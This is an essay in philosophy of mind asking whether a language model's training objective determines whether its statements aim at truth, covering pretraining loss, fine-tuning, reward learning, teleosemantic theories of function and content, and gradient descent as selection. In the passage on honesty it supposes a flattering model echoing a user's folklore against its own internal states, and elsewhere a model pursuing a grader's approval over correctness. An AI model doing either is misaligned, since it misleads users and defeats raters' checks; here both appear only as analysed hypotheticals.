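# Does a training objective fix what a language model's assertions aim at?

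## The question, the training process and the aim of assertion

A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, using patterns extracted from a very large body of human writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Much of their output takes the form of factual statements, and philosophers disagree about what these statements aim at. The candidates include truth, resemblance to human writing, and the approval of the people who rate the answers. A common argument starts from the *training objective*, the quantity that training raises or lowers by adjusting the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns input into output). According to this argument, a model's statements aim only at being probable text, because developers first train it to predict text.

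A language model given the words "Bats are" may add "blind". The sentence is false, since bats can see, and fruit bats see well. Good chatbots now rarely make this mistake when asked directly, but the belief is widespread and a model can easily pick it up from its training text. The model may have malfunctioned, like a thermometer that shows 30 degrees in a snowstorm. It may have worked perfectly, because people do write that bats are blind and it was meant to continue text the way people do. Or it may have been trying to tell the truth and had bad information. Each explanation assumes a different view of what the output was supposed to be, and the natural place to look for evidence about which view is right is the process that produced the model.

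### How developers train a language model

Language models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by weighted connections. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to improve the network's score on some task. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) divide the making of a chatbot into *pretraining*, on a corpus that often runs to trillions of words, and then *fine-tuning*, which turns the result into something people can talk to.

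In pretraining the network receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every *token* (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The passage itself supplies the right answer. The standard measure of error is the *cross-entropy loss*: take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the negative logarithm of it, and add up the results over the whole corpus. Written as a formula, the definition in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) comes to

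$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{w \in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \ln p_\theta\left(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}\right)$$

Here *D* is the corpus, *w* a single text in it, *T<sub>w</sub>* the length of that text in tokens, *w<sub>t</sub>* the token at position *t*, and *θ* the model's weights.

Suppose a text in the corpus contains the sentence "Bats are blind". If a model gives "blind" a probability of 0.6, its loss at that token is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. If it gives "blind" a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.61, and training will raise that probability. Now suppose "Bats are" occurs many times and "blind" follows in a fraction *q* of the cases. If *p* is the model's probability for "blind", and all other continuations are grouped together, the average loss is −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *p* = *q*. The best predictor therefore matches how often people write "blind" after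 "Bats are". Whether bats are actually blind can affect the loss only by affecting what people write.

This fits the finding that models repeat falsehoods common among humans. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) connects that finding to the lack of any built-in preference for truth in the objective. Text can also mislead when nobody has a false belief. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, mention that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

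A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given "Are bats blind?", it may add four more questions, as if the text were a quiz. Developers address this with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which they collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to predict the responses. The loss is still cross-entropy, but the training text now consists of answers that somebody selected for being helpful.

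The next step usually changes the objective itself. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare or rate the model's responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly. A standard version maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(y,x)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

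where *r*(*y*, *x*) is the reward for response *y* to prompt *x*. The subtracted term grows as the model drifts from *p*<sub>ref</sub>, the model as it stood before this step, and *β* sets how heavily the drift counts.

For questions with checkable answers, developers can replace the reward model with an automatic test. A program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code, and awards 1 for success and 0 for failure. The reward then depends on correctness as the test measures it, rather than on whether a rater found the answer convincing. Someone could easily write an answer key for "Are bats blind?", but if they believed the folklore that bats are blind, the key would reward the wrong answer.

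These objectives can call for different outputs even when the question stays the same. Wagner and Abend use the example of a biased coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. A model that matches its corpus will produce "heads" as often as the corpus does, which includes reproducing any habit people may have of writing "heads" when they make up a coin toss. A model rewarded for each correct prediction should answer "heads" every time, because that maximises the number of correct predictions. Someone who wants to know the chances would do better with a model that says in words that the chance of heads is 70 per cent.

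### What it means to aim at truth

The phrase "belief aims at truth" comes from Bernard Williams's 1973 essay *Deciding to Believe*, which deals with plain factual beliefs, such as the belief that it is raining. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief*, Williams meant three things by it: truth and falsehood are ways of assessing beliefs; to believe something is to believe that it is true; and to say "I believe that *p*" is normally a qualified way of asserting *p*. Later philosophers have used the phrase for a single feature that sets belief apart from other attitudes. For example, it is a mistake to believe that snow is black, but not to imagine it.

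On one literal reading, an aim is a goal that someone or something has. Velleman, in *The Possibility of Practical Reason* (1996), uses "acceptance" for the attitude of regarding a proposition as true. People accept things for the sake of argument when they make an assumption, and for fun when they imagine. A belief, on his account, is an acceptance that aims to accept the proposition if it is true, and not otherwise. The person need not have this aim, consciously or otherwise, because it can belong to the mechanisms that form and revise the belief. *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* (2011), a Harvard course handout on Velleman's later essay "On the Aim of Belief", describes such a mechanism as a system within the believer that natural selection, or education and training, has designed to ensure that only truths gain acceptance. On this view, a trained mechanism in a language model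 could aim at truth without anyone intending anything, provided that the model has something like acceptance.

The goal reading has well-known difficulties. The handout gives a counterexample from the philosopher Rosen. A history teacher tells you to imagine the Battle of Waterloo as accurately as you can, and you try to imagine only what happened. Your imagining aims at truth, but it is not belief. The encyclopedia reports another objection, from David Owens, that compares belief with guessing. A guesser also aims at the truth, but can weigh that aim against others, such as winning a larger prize. Believers do not seem able to do this. People offered a thousand pounds to believe that bats are blind have a reason to try, but the money is not evidence that bats are blind, and they cannot treat it as if it were.

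On the other reading, an aim is a standard that applies to a thing. A belief is correct if and only if it is true, whatever the believer wants. The standard still applies when people constantly fall short of it, just as the rules of chess still apply to a player who makes an illegal move. Shah and Velleman (2005) argue in *Doxastic Deliberation* that the concept of belief needs such a standard in addition to a mechanism that tracks truth. Wishful thinking influences real beliefs, so the mechanism must be loose enough to allow it. But a loose mechanism cannot explain why people deliberating about whether to believe something can consider only whether it is true. Velleman had earlier tried to derive the standard from the mechanism, but he gave this up after Shah objected that how an attitude is regulated does not necessarily settle how it ought to turn out.

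Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, denies that belief has a special standard. He holds that any valid prescriptions about what to believe come from general considerations of value, such as moral or personal ones.

Assertion is the public counterpart of belief. A speaker who asserts something commits to its truth, which is why "Bats are blind, but I don't believe it" sounds odd even though both halves could be true. It is disputed whether a language model can make such a commitment, and so whether it can assert anything in this full sense. A weaker definition leaves that question open. An output *aims at truth* if being false makes it a failure by its own function or goal. A function here is what a thing is supposed to do, as hearts are supposed to pump blood. The function or goal must be the output's own because a reader can mark any false sentence wrong, even one in a fairy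 tale, which does not aim at truth.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who remarks that a chatbot "tells the truth" or "has no regard for truth" could have any of the following in mind.

1. *Truth conditions*: the model's outputs are true or false depending on how things are.
2. *Function*: the outputs are supposed to be true, so that a false one is a malfunction.
3. *Goal*: the model has the goal of saying true things, and this goal guides what it produces.
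4. *Reliability*: the outputs are mostly true.

An output can have truth conditions without having the function of being true. A model asked for a scene in a haunted house may give a frightened character the line "Bats are blind". The line is false, and any reader can say what would make it true, but its falsity doesn't make the scene worse. Truth conditions also need some explanation. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* points out that "bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, so the same sentence can express two different propositions. When a human speaks, it is natural to say that the speaker's intention determines which one is expressed. The paper concludes that a model's outputs are meaningless.

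A function does not require a goal either. A zoo might put up a sign to inform visitors, with the text "Bats are blind". The sign is bad because it is false, but it has no goals. A model could be in the same position if training preserved some of its internal states because they led to true answers, while nothing in the model represented truth as something to pursue.

Having the goal of saying true things also doesn't guarantee success. A sincere student who learned zoology from a book of folklore will be wrong about bats and probably about other animals, and a model with that goal would do just as badly if it had learned from the same book.

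A model can reliably produce true statements without having truth as a goal or function. If it predicts the text of a carefully edited encyclopedia, it will produce mostly true sentences because that is what the encyclopedia contains. If it predicts a book of folklore instead, it will produce falsehoods while being just as skilled a predictor. A high score on a test of factual accuracy, taken alone, is therefore weak evidence that a model's statements aim at truth, and a list of its errors is equally weak evidence that they do not.

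A model is *truthful* if it says what is true, and *honest* if it says what its internal states represent as true. If those states represent bats as blind, a model that outputs "Bats are blind" is honest but mistaken. If they represent bats as sighted, and the model gives the same answer because the user plainly believes the folklore, it is dishonest. A flattering model could also be truthful but dishonest, if it agreed with a well-informed user when its own internal states represented the matter falsely. Millière and Buckner list honesty among the norms that developers try to instil with human-ranked responses, but human raters can compare an answer only with what they know or can look up, not with the model's internal states.

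The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech produced with no concern for whether it is true. He contrasted it with lying, because a liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. Several critics have applied the word to chatbots, arguing that a system trained to produce plausible sequences of words can have no concern for truth.

### The determination thesis

That criticism needs a premise that links the objective to the aim. The most ambitious candidate is the *determination thesis*:

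> Any two models trained on the same objective must have outputs with the same aim.

The thesis is that if developers trained two models on the same objective, the models' outputs have the same aim. It leaves open which aim goes with which objective. A critic may combine it with the view that training a model to predict text makes its outputs aim at plausibility, and an optimist may combine it with the view that rewarding correct answers makes a model's outputs aim at truth.

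"The same objective" can mean two things. In the narrow sense, it means the same formula, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning share an objective, as do a model trained on encyclopedias and one trained on ghost stories. In the wide sense, it also includes the source of the values used in the formula, such as the corpus, the human raters or the answer key. The thesis is easier to defend in the wide sense, because fewer pairs of models then count as having the same objective.

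A single pair of models would refute the thesis on both readings if they shared a formula, data and grader, differed only in such things as their random starting weights, the order of the examples or the network architecture, and produced outputs with different aims. A false "Bats are blind" would then fail by the function or goal of one model's output but not by that of the other's. Different behaviour is not enough to show different aims, because one model may simply be more accurate, as two thermometers can differ in quality and have the same function. Matching behaviour would not establish the thesis either, since a model that pursued correct answers and a model that pursued the grader's approval would give the same answers wherever the grader rewards correctness.

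Millière and Buckner rightly warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, the inference that a model can only predict tokens because its developers pretrained it to predict tokens. The inference fails because developers also fine-tune models, and because the objective that shaped a system is not a full description of what the system does. This does not refute the determination thesis, since a defender can grant that models translate, prove theorems and write software, and still maintain that the objective fixes what these activities are for. Shah's objection to Velleman comes closer to refuting it. If the regulation of a human belief does not by itself settle the standard that applies to the belief, anyone who thinks the regulation of a model's outputs does settle the standard for those outputs needs an argument for the difference.

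A weaker claim is that the training objective *constrains* the aim, ruling out some aims or making them less likely but leaving more than one open. Millière and Buckner take a similar position on capacities, since they think it plausible that the objective and the data limit what a model can learn and represent. The claim about constraint is too weak if the determination thesis is true, and too strong if the objective makes no difference to the aim. The objective would make no difference if the aims of a model's statements came entirely from the people who deploy and use it, so that the same statement had one aim in a medical reference tool and another in a game. Deciding between these possibilities first requires an account of what gives a state or an output a function of its own.

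## How a history of selection can give a state a function and a content

A heart regularly pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only pumping is its function. A heart that pumps badly is defective however loudly it thumps, and a silent heart that pumped well would be healthy. Nobody designed hearts, so a theory of function has to explain this difference without mentioning a designer's intentions. One influential explanation is that animals have hearts because hearts pumped blood in the past, not because they thumped.

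### Functions as selected effects

Larry Wright gave this idea its modern form in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), he proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z and Z is a consequence of X's being there. This formula is so general that it counts too many effects as functions. Christopher Boorse's counterexamples include a leaking gas hose in a laboratory. The gas knocks out the scientist who would have mended the hose, so the leak persists because it knocks the scientist out, but nobody would call that the leak's function.

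Later versions replace "is there because" with a history of selection. Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, identifies a trait's proper function with the effect for which natural selection favoured it. In full, her definition makes the function of a heart whatever earlier hearts did that contributed to the ancestors' inclusive fitness (roughly, their success in passing on genes, including through relatives) and so caused the genes behind hearts to be selected. Ruth Millikan gave a more general definition in a 1984 book and defended it in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989). On her view, an item has a function if it exists because earlier items with a similar trait were copied, partly because of that trait. Buller reads the short formula "what it was selected for" as an abbreviation of these fuller definitions. A function of this kind is called a *selected function*.

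The main rival account leaves history out. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, denies that a function explains why a natural object is present. A sundial's pointer is there because somebody wanted a shadow that tells the time. Suppose instead that a stone fell from a ruined building onto a mosaic, and local people have used its shadow to tell the time for centuries. The stone may have the same function, but it isn't there because it casts a shadow. Cummins thinks hearts are like the stone. No agent put them there for a reason, so what they do is causally irrelevant to their presence. On this account, a function explains the behaviour of the larger system. A heart's function is the contribution it makes now to some capacity of the animal, such as delivering oxygen to the tissues.

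A defender of selected functions can agree that no heart came into existence because of its own pumping. Hearts exist today partly because earlier hearts pumped and so kept ancestors alive long enough to breed. Cummins's sundial argument therefore works against explaining a heart by its own effects, but not against explaining it by the effects of earlier hearts.

The two accounts differ most over hearts that fail. Consider a heart with a hole in the wall between its chambers, which cannot circulate enough blood to sustain life. On Cummins's account, it lacks the function of doing so because it cannot make that contribution. On the historical account, it still has the function because its ancestors pumped blood, and it malfunctions because it fails to perform that function. Millikan's main complaint about non-historical accounts is that they deal badly with items that cannot perform their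 functions. Some of Cummins's allies answer that an abnormal heart is just a statistically unusual one, but then a damaged heart would become normal if a disease damaged most hearts. Others, including Cummins, don't think a theory of function needs to provide for malfunction.

Millikan, among others, accepts that biologists may use both notions of function, the historical one to explain why a trait exists and the other to explain how an organism works. But only the historical notion supplies a standard that a thing can fail to meet by doing something else. This kind of failure applies to hearts and, perhaps, to beliefs. However, "This heart is supposed to pump" describes the heart's history and does not by itself imply that anybody ought to do anything. Shah's objection about how attitudes ought to turn out therefore still stands if "ought" expresses a real obligation.

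A trait can also lose a function. Selection favoured the forelimbs of penguins' ancestors for flight, but penguins' flippers do not have the function of flying. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore proposed that recent selection determines a trait's present function. Selection can continue after a trait has become universal, by removing harmful mutations as they arise. In 2022, Christie and colleagues objected that evolution is often too complicated for a simple story about what a trait was favoured for doing, since a trait's benefit may depend on how many other individuals already have it. Samir Okasha has replied that this difficulty is smaller if populations usually settle into a stable equilibrium.

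### Selection for and selection of

Pumping and thumping always occurred together in ancestral hearts, so selection that preserved pumping hearts also preserved thumping ones. In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober used a child's toy to distinguish selection *of* objects from selection *for* a property. The toy is a closed tube containing balls of several sizes, divided by perforated discs whose holes get smaller from top to bottom. When a child shakes the tube, only the smallest balls reach the bottom. All the smallest balls are green, and none of the others are. Shaking the tube therefore results in selection *of* green balls but selection *for* smallness, since the balls reach the bottom because of their size and not their colour.

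A property is selected for only if it causes things to be kept, rather than merely accompanying the property that does. One way to test this is to change one property, hold the other fixed, and see whether the change affects what remains. Small balls painted red still fall to the bottom, while a green ball made larger sticks higher up, so size makes the difference and colour doesn't. We can only imagine such changes to the heart, but the result is just as clear. Ancestors whose hearts pumped silently would have done as well as the actual ancestors, but those whose hearts thumped without pumping would have died.

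The test separates a cause from whatever merely accompanies it, but several links in one causal chain can all pass it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes an antelope population in which selection favoured an altered form of haemoglobin. The new form increased oxygen uptake, which let the antelopes climb higher and reach richer summer pasture, which improved their health and their chances of breeding. If the extra oxygen had not let them climb, or the high ground had offered no better grass, the new form would not have spread in this way. Selection was for the whole sequence, so anyone who asks for *the* function of the altered haemoglobin has to say which link matters and why.

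### From function to content

A heart has a function but is not about anything. *Teleosemantics* is the family of theories according to which the content of a representation (what it represents as being the case) depends on functions, such as those of the systems that produce and use it.

Functions are needed to explain how an internal state can be in error. On a simple causal theory, a state means "cat" if cats, and only cats, cause it. Suppose Joan sees a small fox in poor light and takes it for a cat. Because a fox has caused the state, the theory implies that it meant something like "cat or small fox" all along, and Joan has made no mistake. Every apparent error becomes true in the same way, because its cause is added to the content. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Giving the state a function solves the problem in outline, because a state that is supposed to occur when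 there is a cat can also occur when there isn't one, just as a heart can fail to pump.

Fred Dretske developed this answer using the notion of indication. On his strict definition, a state indicates a condition only if the condition holds, so indication is never false. But a state can have the *function* of indicating something and fail to do so. He then raised a difficulty posed by certain marine bacteria, which contain tiny magnets that align with the magnetic field and steer them down into mud with little oxygen. Oxygen kills these bacteria, so a person holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths. The magnets have then failed if their function is to indicate low-oxygen mud, but have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Sober's test does not decide between these functions, because the bacteria would have died if the field had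 pointed elsewhere, and also if it had pointed down to mud full of oxygen.

### What the frog's signal means

The standard case for this dispute is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things. When one passes, the frog's visual system produces a signal, and motor mechanisms respond by shooting out the tongue. Most such things in the frog's surroundings are edible, and many are flies. The signal could mean that there is a fly, that there is food, or that there is a small, dark, moving thing, and which signals count as errors depends on which of these it means.

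| What sets off the signal | "Fly" | "Food" | "Small, dark, moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | true | true | true |
| An edible beetle that looks similar | false | true | true |
| A dark pellet thrown past the frog | false | false | true |
| An experimenter's hand, when the frog has brain damage | false | false | false |

Sober's test seems to eliminate being a fly as a candidate. If the frog's ancestors had eaten beetles with the same look and food value, selection would have favoured the same mechanism, so being a fly made no difference. The other two properties did make a difference, because the snapping would have been useless without the food value and would not have happened without the look. Both lie on the same causal path, and theories of content differ over which one is the content.

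Millikan holds that the frog's signal represents food. On her account, a *producer* makes a representation and a *consumer* responds to it, and selection or learning has fitted the two to work together. The content is whatever had to match the signal for past consumers to do what they are for, and so help to preserve themselves. The frog's prey-catching system is for getting food into the frog. Past systems of this kind succeeded only when there was food at the place and time of the signal, since small dark pellets would not have fed the frogs.

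The same procedure gives contents to signals between animals. A beaver that senses danger slaps its tail on the water, and nearby beavers dive. Diving in response to a slap protected their ancestors when there was danger at the place and time of the slap, so a slap means that there is danger at that place and time. A slap at a different pond an hour later means danger there and then. The content varies systematically with the signal, which Millikan compares to a mapping rule. Honeybee dances have a richer rule, in which the direction and length of part of the dance correspond to the direction and distance of nectar.

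Neander holds that the frog's signal represents a small, dark, moving thing, because she derives a sensory state's content from what the system producing it is supposed to respond to. A system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something. The frog's eye and brain respond to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that the system never had. Light from the object also causes the signal, but Neander adds a condition that excludes it, because the visual system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round.

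Each proposal has a problem. Millikan's seems to make the content too specific. An infected fly would not have helped an ancestral frog, and neither would a fly with a hungry crow beside it, so perhaps the signal means "uninfected food with no crow nearby". She replies that the visual system would need access to some cue that carried information about infection or crows, and there is none. This reply makes the content depend partly on the producer, and it is not obvious how that fits her earlier statements, in which the content depended mostly on the consumer. Neander's proposal avoids the problem of the infected fly, but it also means that a healthy frog that swallows a pellet has represented the pellet correctly, even though it goes hungry. Neander can point to the science of vision, which explains what an animal sees by starting from visible features, and on her theory the brain-damaged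 frog is still wrong about the hand.

Paul Pietroski's example of the kimu, an imaginary animal, sharpens the disagreement. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an internal state that occurs when they see red. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill each morning to see the red sunrise. The climb happens to take them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and selection favours the mutation for that reason alone. On Neander's account, the state means that something is red. On Millikan's, it means that the place is free of snorf, even though a kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to get to a red flag.

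Suppose a second population faces the same predators but escapes them through a different mechanism, by developing the ability to smell snorf. Millikan's procedure would make both populations' signals about the same danger, while Neander's would make one about a colour and the other about a smell. The *determination thesis*, on which the same objective must produce the same aim, faces a similar difficulty, because if content depends partly on what a mechanism can respond to, the pressure that shaped the mechanism does not settle the content by itself.

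A few philosophers still defend "fly". Manolo Martínez argues that the content is the natural kind that explains why small, dark, moving things in the frog's world are so often nutritious. Others, such as Karl Bergman, accept that the frog's signal has no fully determinate content. Bergman thinks the indeterminacy is mild, like vagueness, and need not spread to human beliefs. On this view, a signal triggered by a pellet is neither clearly an error nor clearly correct. That seems reasonable for a frog, but it would be harder to accept for a person, or for a system whose statements people want to check.

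Papineau's theory starts from creatures with beliefs and desires. A desire's content is the effect that selection or learning favoured it for producing, and a belief's content is the condition that would guarantee the success of actions based on it. If you want food and a belief leads you to go to the fridge, its content is that there is food there. But no action is based on one belief alone. You also need to be right about where the fridge is, so Papineau proposes to work out each belief's content by comparing the different sets of beliefs it belongs to.

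### How a false signal can still be a failure

All these theories separate what a state means from what causes it on a given occasion. They can therefore explain misrepresentation, because a state's content depends on what it is supposed to correspond to, whether or not it actually does.

On Millikan's account, a beaver's tail slap can mean danger even if most slaps are false alarms. Suppose that a beaver loses 1 unit of energy by diving unnecessarily and 1,000 by ignoring a real danger. If only one slap in a hundred is true, a beaver loses an average of 10 units per slap by ignoring slaps and about 1 by diving. Selection could therefore preserve the habit of diving at every slap.

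An error can also occur when nothing is broken. If the frog's signal means "food", it is false when a pellet sets it off, but the frog's eyes and brain may be working perfectly in surroundings that have changed. Millikan makes the general point that a device may have to work in conditions that are not normal for performing its function. A device with no fault can then fail to perform its function, as when a healthy heart has too little blood to pump after an injury.

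On Millikan's account, the function of the frog's visual system is to supply signals that match the presence of food, because the prey-catching system depends on that match. These signals *aim at truth* in a clear sense, because a signal that doesn't match has failed at its function. Not every state with a content aims at truth in this way. A desire for food has a content, but its function is to change the world rather than to match it. A state could also, in principle, mean "food" but have the function of getting the frog to practise snapping, and then it would do no harm if it were false. Whether a state aims at truth depends on how the truth of such states contributed to selection keeping them.

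### Learning, and things that have no ancestors

Evolution is too slow to have selected for each thought about carburettors individually, so most teleosemanticists allow other sources of function. Millikan accepts functions that an item derives from the mechanism that made it. For example, an octopus can produce a skin pattern that no octopus has had before. The pattern still has the function of hiding the octopus against the rocks around it, because the mechanism that produced it has the function of producing patterns that hide the octopus. Similarly, a mechanism for learning to recognise faces could give you a state whose function is to recognise your new neighbour. Justin Garson goes further and counts selection within a single lifetime as a source of function, even when nothing is copied, as when the brain keeps some connections and loses others.

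Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory makes such cases central. In his view a system has representations if it produces some outcome in a particular way, which has to meet these conditions:

- The outcome is *robust*: the system achieves it from a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not qualify, but one that also closes them when the light changes does, barely.
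- Something has *stabilised* the outcome. This can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's past contribution to the system's own survival. Shea also allows a designer's purposes to do the work of stabilisation.
- The system achieves the outcome by means of internal components that stand in relations to the world that it can exploit. A component may correlate with some feature of the surroundings, or the relations between several components may mirror relations between things outside, as the distances between points on a map mirror distances between towns.

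A rat that learns a maze for food can meet all three conditions. It reaches the food from different starting points, rewards have stabilised the habit, and states in its brain correlate with places in the maze. Those states can therefore represent places in a maze that no ancestor of the rat saw. Shea's account does not require a neat division into producer and consumer, so it suits brains in which many parts influence each other.

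Shea's conditions are so general that plants and bacteria appear to meet them too. Tyler Burge has argued, against teleosemantics in general, that attributing representations to such simple organisms adds nothing to an ordinary biological explanation. Shea's supporters reply that content explains how a system succeeds. It reaches food, for example, because an internal state correctly represents where the food is. This reply is more convincing for the rat, which can use one state to plan different routes, than for a flower that closes in the dark.

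### Swampman

Theories that rest on history have a well-known counterexample. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, assembles an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and talks about philosophy. No process selected any of his parts for anything, so if functions require selection, his heart has no function. If content requires function, he also has no beliefs, and his vision can't be accurate or inaccurate. Many people find this impossible to accept. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, traces the problem to the general claim that an organism's history affects the content of its present thoughts, a claim these theories accept in order to explain error better.

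Some defenders try to weaken the intuition that Swampman has thoughts. Every actual complex organ that looks designed for a job came from selection or design. Neander suggests that people who attribute functions to Swampman's eyes are relying on this pattern in a case where it fails, and that attributing thoughts to him may be the same mistake. The suggestion is harder to accept for thoughts than for eyes. If Swampman has conscious experiences like Davidson's, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that looks like a state with content.

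Millikan replies that a theory of representation describes a scientific category, and that such categories group things that resemble each other for a good reason, so that what scientists learn from some members carries over to the rest. Human beings resemble each other because they share a history, but Swampman resembles them by accident. He is therefore no more a representing system than he is a member of *Homo sapiens*, as Richmond (2025) explains the argument in *What Really Lives in the Swamp?*. Papineau instead argues that teleosemantics describes what representations are in the actual world, as chemistry describes water, so a merely possible creature does not refute it. Peter Schulte objects that this gives up too much, because if a creature could have beliefs without selection, it is hard to maintain that selection is what having beliefs consists in.

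Richmond accepts Millikan's point that Swampman does not provide an example of representation, but thinks he can still be useful. A teacher might imagine a physics laboratory in a universe without conscious beings to show that explanations in quantum mechanics work without consciousness. The imaginary laboratory need not be a real specimen of anything. Likewise, someone can remove the history from an explanation of behaviour and ask whether the explanation still succeeds. If it does, the explanation did not need the history. The reply about scientific categories does not answer this version of the objection, so defenders still need to say what exactly a history explains about a creature's present behaviour.

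Other philosophers change the theory. Bence Nanay drops the historical requirement and ties a trait's function to what would contribute to the organism's fitness. This gives Swampman functions at once, though critics doubt that the result is a theory of function. Shea still requires a history, but a shorter one. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren 2026) describes him as holding that a new Swampman has no settled contents but acquires them as he interacts with his surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. This seems the best of the historical replies. It still denies Swampman any beliefs in his first moments, but it allows him to gain them later, and the history it requires is the kind of learning that ordinary people do anyway.

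### Demski's version: what a map was optimised to fit

Abram Demski, who writes about AI safety on the forum LessWrong, has proposed a version of teleosemantics that relies much less on biology. He suggests that something means what it has been optimised to reflect. A map of Paris is about Paris because somebody adjusted the map until it fitted the city. Correlation alone would not explain this, because it runs in both directions. You can learn about the streets from an accurate map, and you can work out what an accurate map looks like from the streets. The optimisation runs in only one direction, because the mapmaker changed the map to fit the streets.

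Whether Swampman's thoughts have content depends on what "optimised" means. Demski, in *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, distinguishes *historical* optimisation, in which some process actually did the optimising, from *structural* optimisation, in which a thing is organised as one would expect if something had optimised it. Swampman's thoughts are structurally optimised, because we can predict them well by assuming that they fit the world. But the universe contains so much gas that somewhere its particles will drift for an instant into the shape "1+1=2", and on the structural reading this pattern has a meaning too. The historical reading excludes both the pattern and Swampman's first thoughts.

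Demski regards this as a choice between two usable notions rather than a dilemma. James Diacoumis, whose comment prompted the discussion, objects that the structural notion is no longer teleosemantics, because the content doesn't come from a history. He would exclude the gas by requiring a producer and a consumer with the right causal roles, which Swampman has and the gas lacks. Demski also suggests, much as Shea does, how Swampman's thoughts could have content on the historical reading. As soon as Swampman looks around and thinks about where he is, his brain becomes the optimiser by correcting his thoughts to fit what he finds, whereas the pattern in the gas falls apart before anything can correct it.

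The difficulty raised by the frog example reappears in a different place in this version. If somebody adjusts a map until tourists stop complaining about it, the map may have been optimised to fit the streets, or to please tourists who never leave the main roads. The finished map could look the same either way. To find out which, one would have to ask what would have happened to a map that was accurate but unpopular, or popular but wrong.

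## Whether gradient descent counts as selection

Training a network is more like repeatedly correcting a single map than like natural selection, because developers make small corrections to one set of weights, whereas natural selection works on many animals that breed and die. Anyone who wants to derive a model's functions from its training has to show that such corrections can give weights functions, as natural selection did for hearts.

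Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that training can give a model's weights functions. Training keeps or changes weights according to their effect on the loss, much as natural selection keeps or removes traits according to their effect on fitness. On this view, the function of a configuration of weights is whatever it does to lower the loss.

### What one step of training keeps

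The usual training method is *gradient descent*. For each weight, a program calculates the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss rises as the weight increases. It then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Consider a toy network that predicts only whether the next word is "blind". It has a weight *a* that counts when the passage begins "Bats are", and a weight *m* that counts when the passage begins "Moles are". The weight that counts is the score *s*, and the network turns it into a probability:

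$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

For the weight that affects the loss, the slope of the loss is *p* − 1 if the next word is "blind" and *p* if it isn't. For the other weight, the slope is zero.

Suppose *a* starts at 0 and *m* at 0.3, both by chance, and the first passage is "Bats are blind". The network gives "blind" a probability of 0.5, so its loss is about 0.69 and the slope for *a* is −0.5. If the program subtracts 0.4 times the slope from each weight, *a* rises to 0.2, and the loss on the same passage would fall to about 0.60. If the next passage is "Bats are mammals", the slope for *a* is about 0.55 and *a* falls to −0.02.

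Now suppose "blind" follows "Bats are" 60 per cent of the time in a long corpus. The upward and downward pushes balance when *p* = 0.6, which happens when *a* is about 0.41. With small enough steps, *a* will settle near that value, and if it is then raised to 0.6, further training will bring it back. So *a* has the value it has because of its effect on the loss. If the corpus never mentions moles, *m* will still be 0.3 at the end, but not because of any effect it had on the loss. It has survived training without acquiring a function, so the argument has to be made separately for each part of a network.

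The argument also extends to the internal states of large networks. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes AlexNet, a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. For each training picture, the network assigns a probability to each category, and training then adjusts its weights towards the correct label. Some pattern of activity inside the network may come to correlate with pictures of pandas. Because of this correlation, training tends to preserve the weights through which the pattern causes the answer "panda". The pattern lasts only while the network processes one picture, so its function has to come from the weights that produce it, much as an octopus's new skin pattern gets its function from the mechanism that produces it. Butlin thinks AlexNet has the function of classifying images but no goals, since it never learned to produce one output for the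 sake of what would come next.

### How far the comparison with evolution holds

A language model's weights do not reproduce. Millikan's general definition of function requires copying, but Garson (2016) rejects this requirement in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*. On his account, a trait's function is the activity that contributed to its being reproduced or retained in a population when others were not. This covers habits as well as connections in the brain. For example, an infant may learn that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a quieter one, and then use the piercing cry more often, which gives that cry a function. Garson argues that the original selected effects theory is attractive because it explains why traits exist and how they can malfunction, and that his version explains both equally well without an arbitrary restriction to things that are copied.

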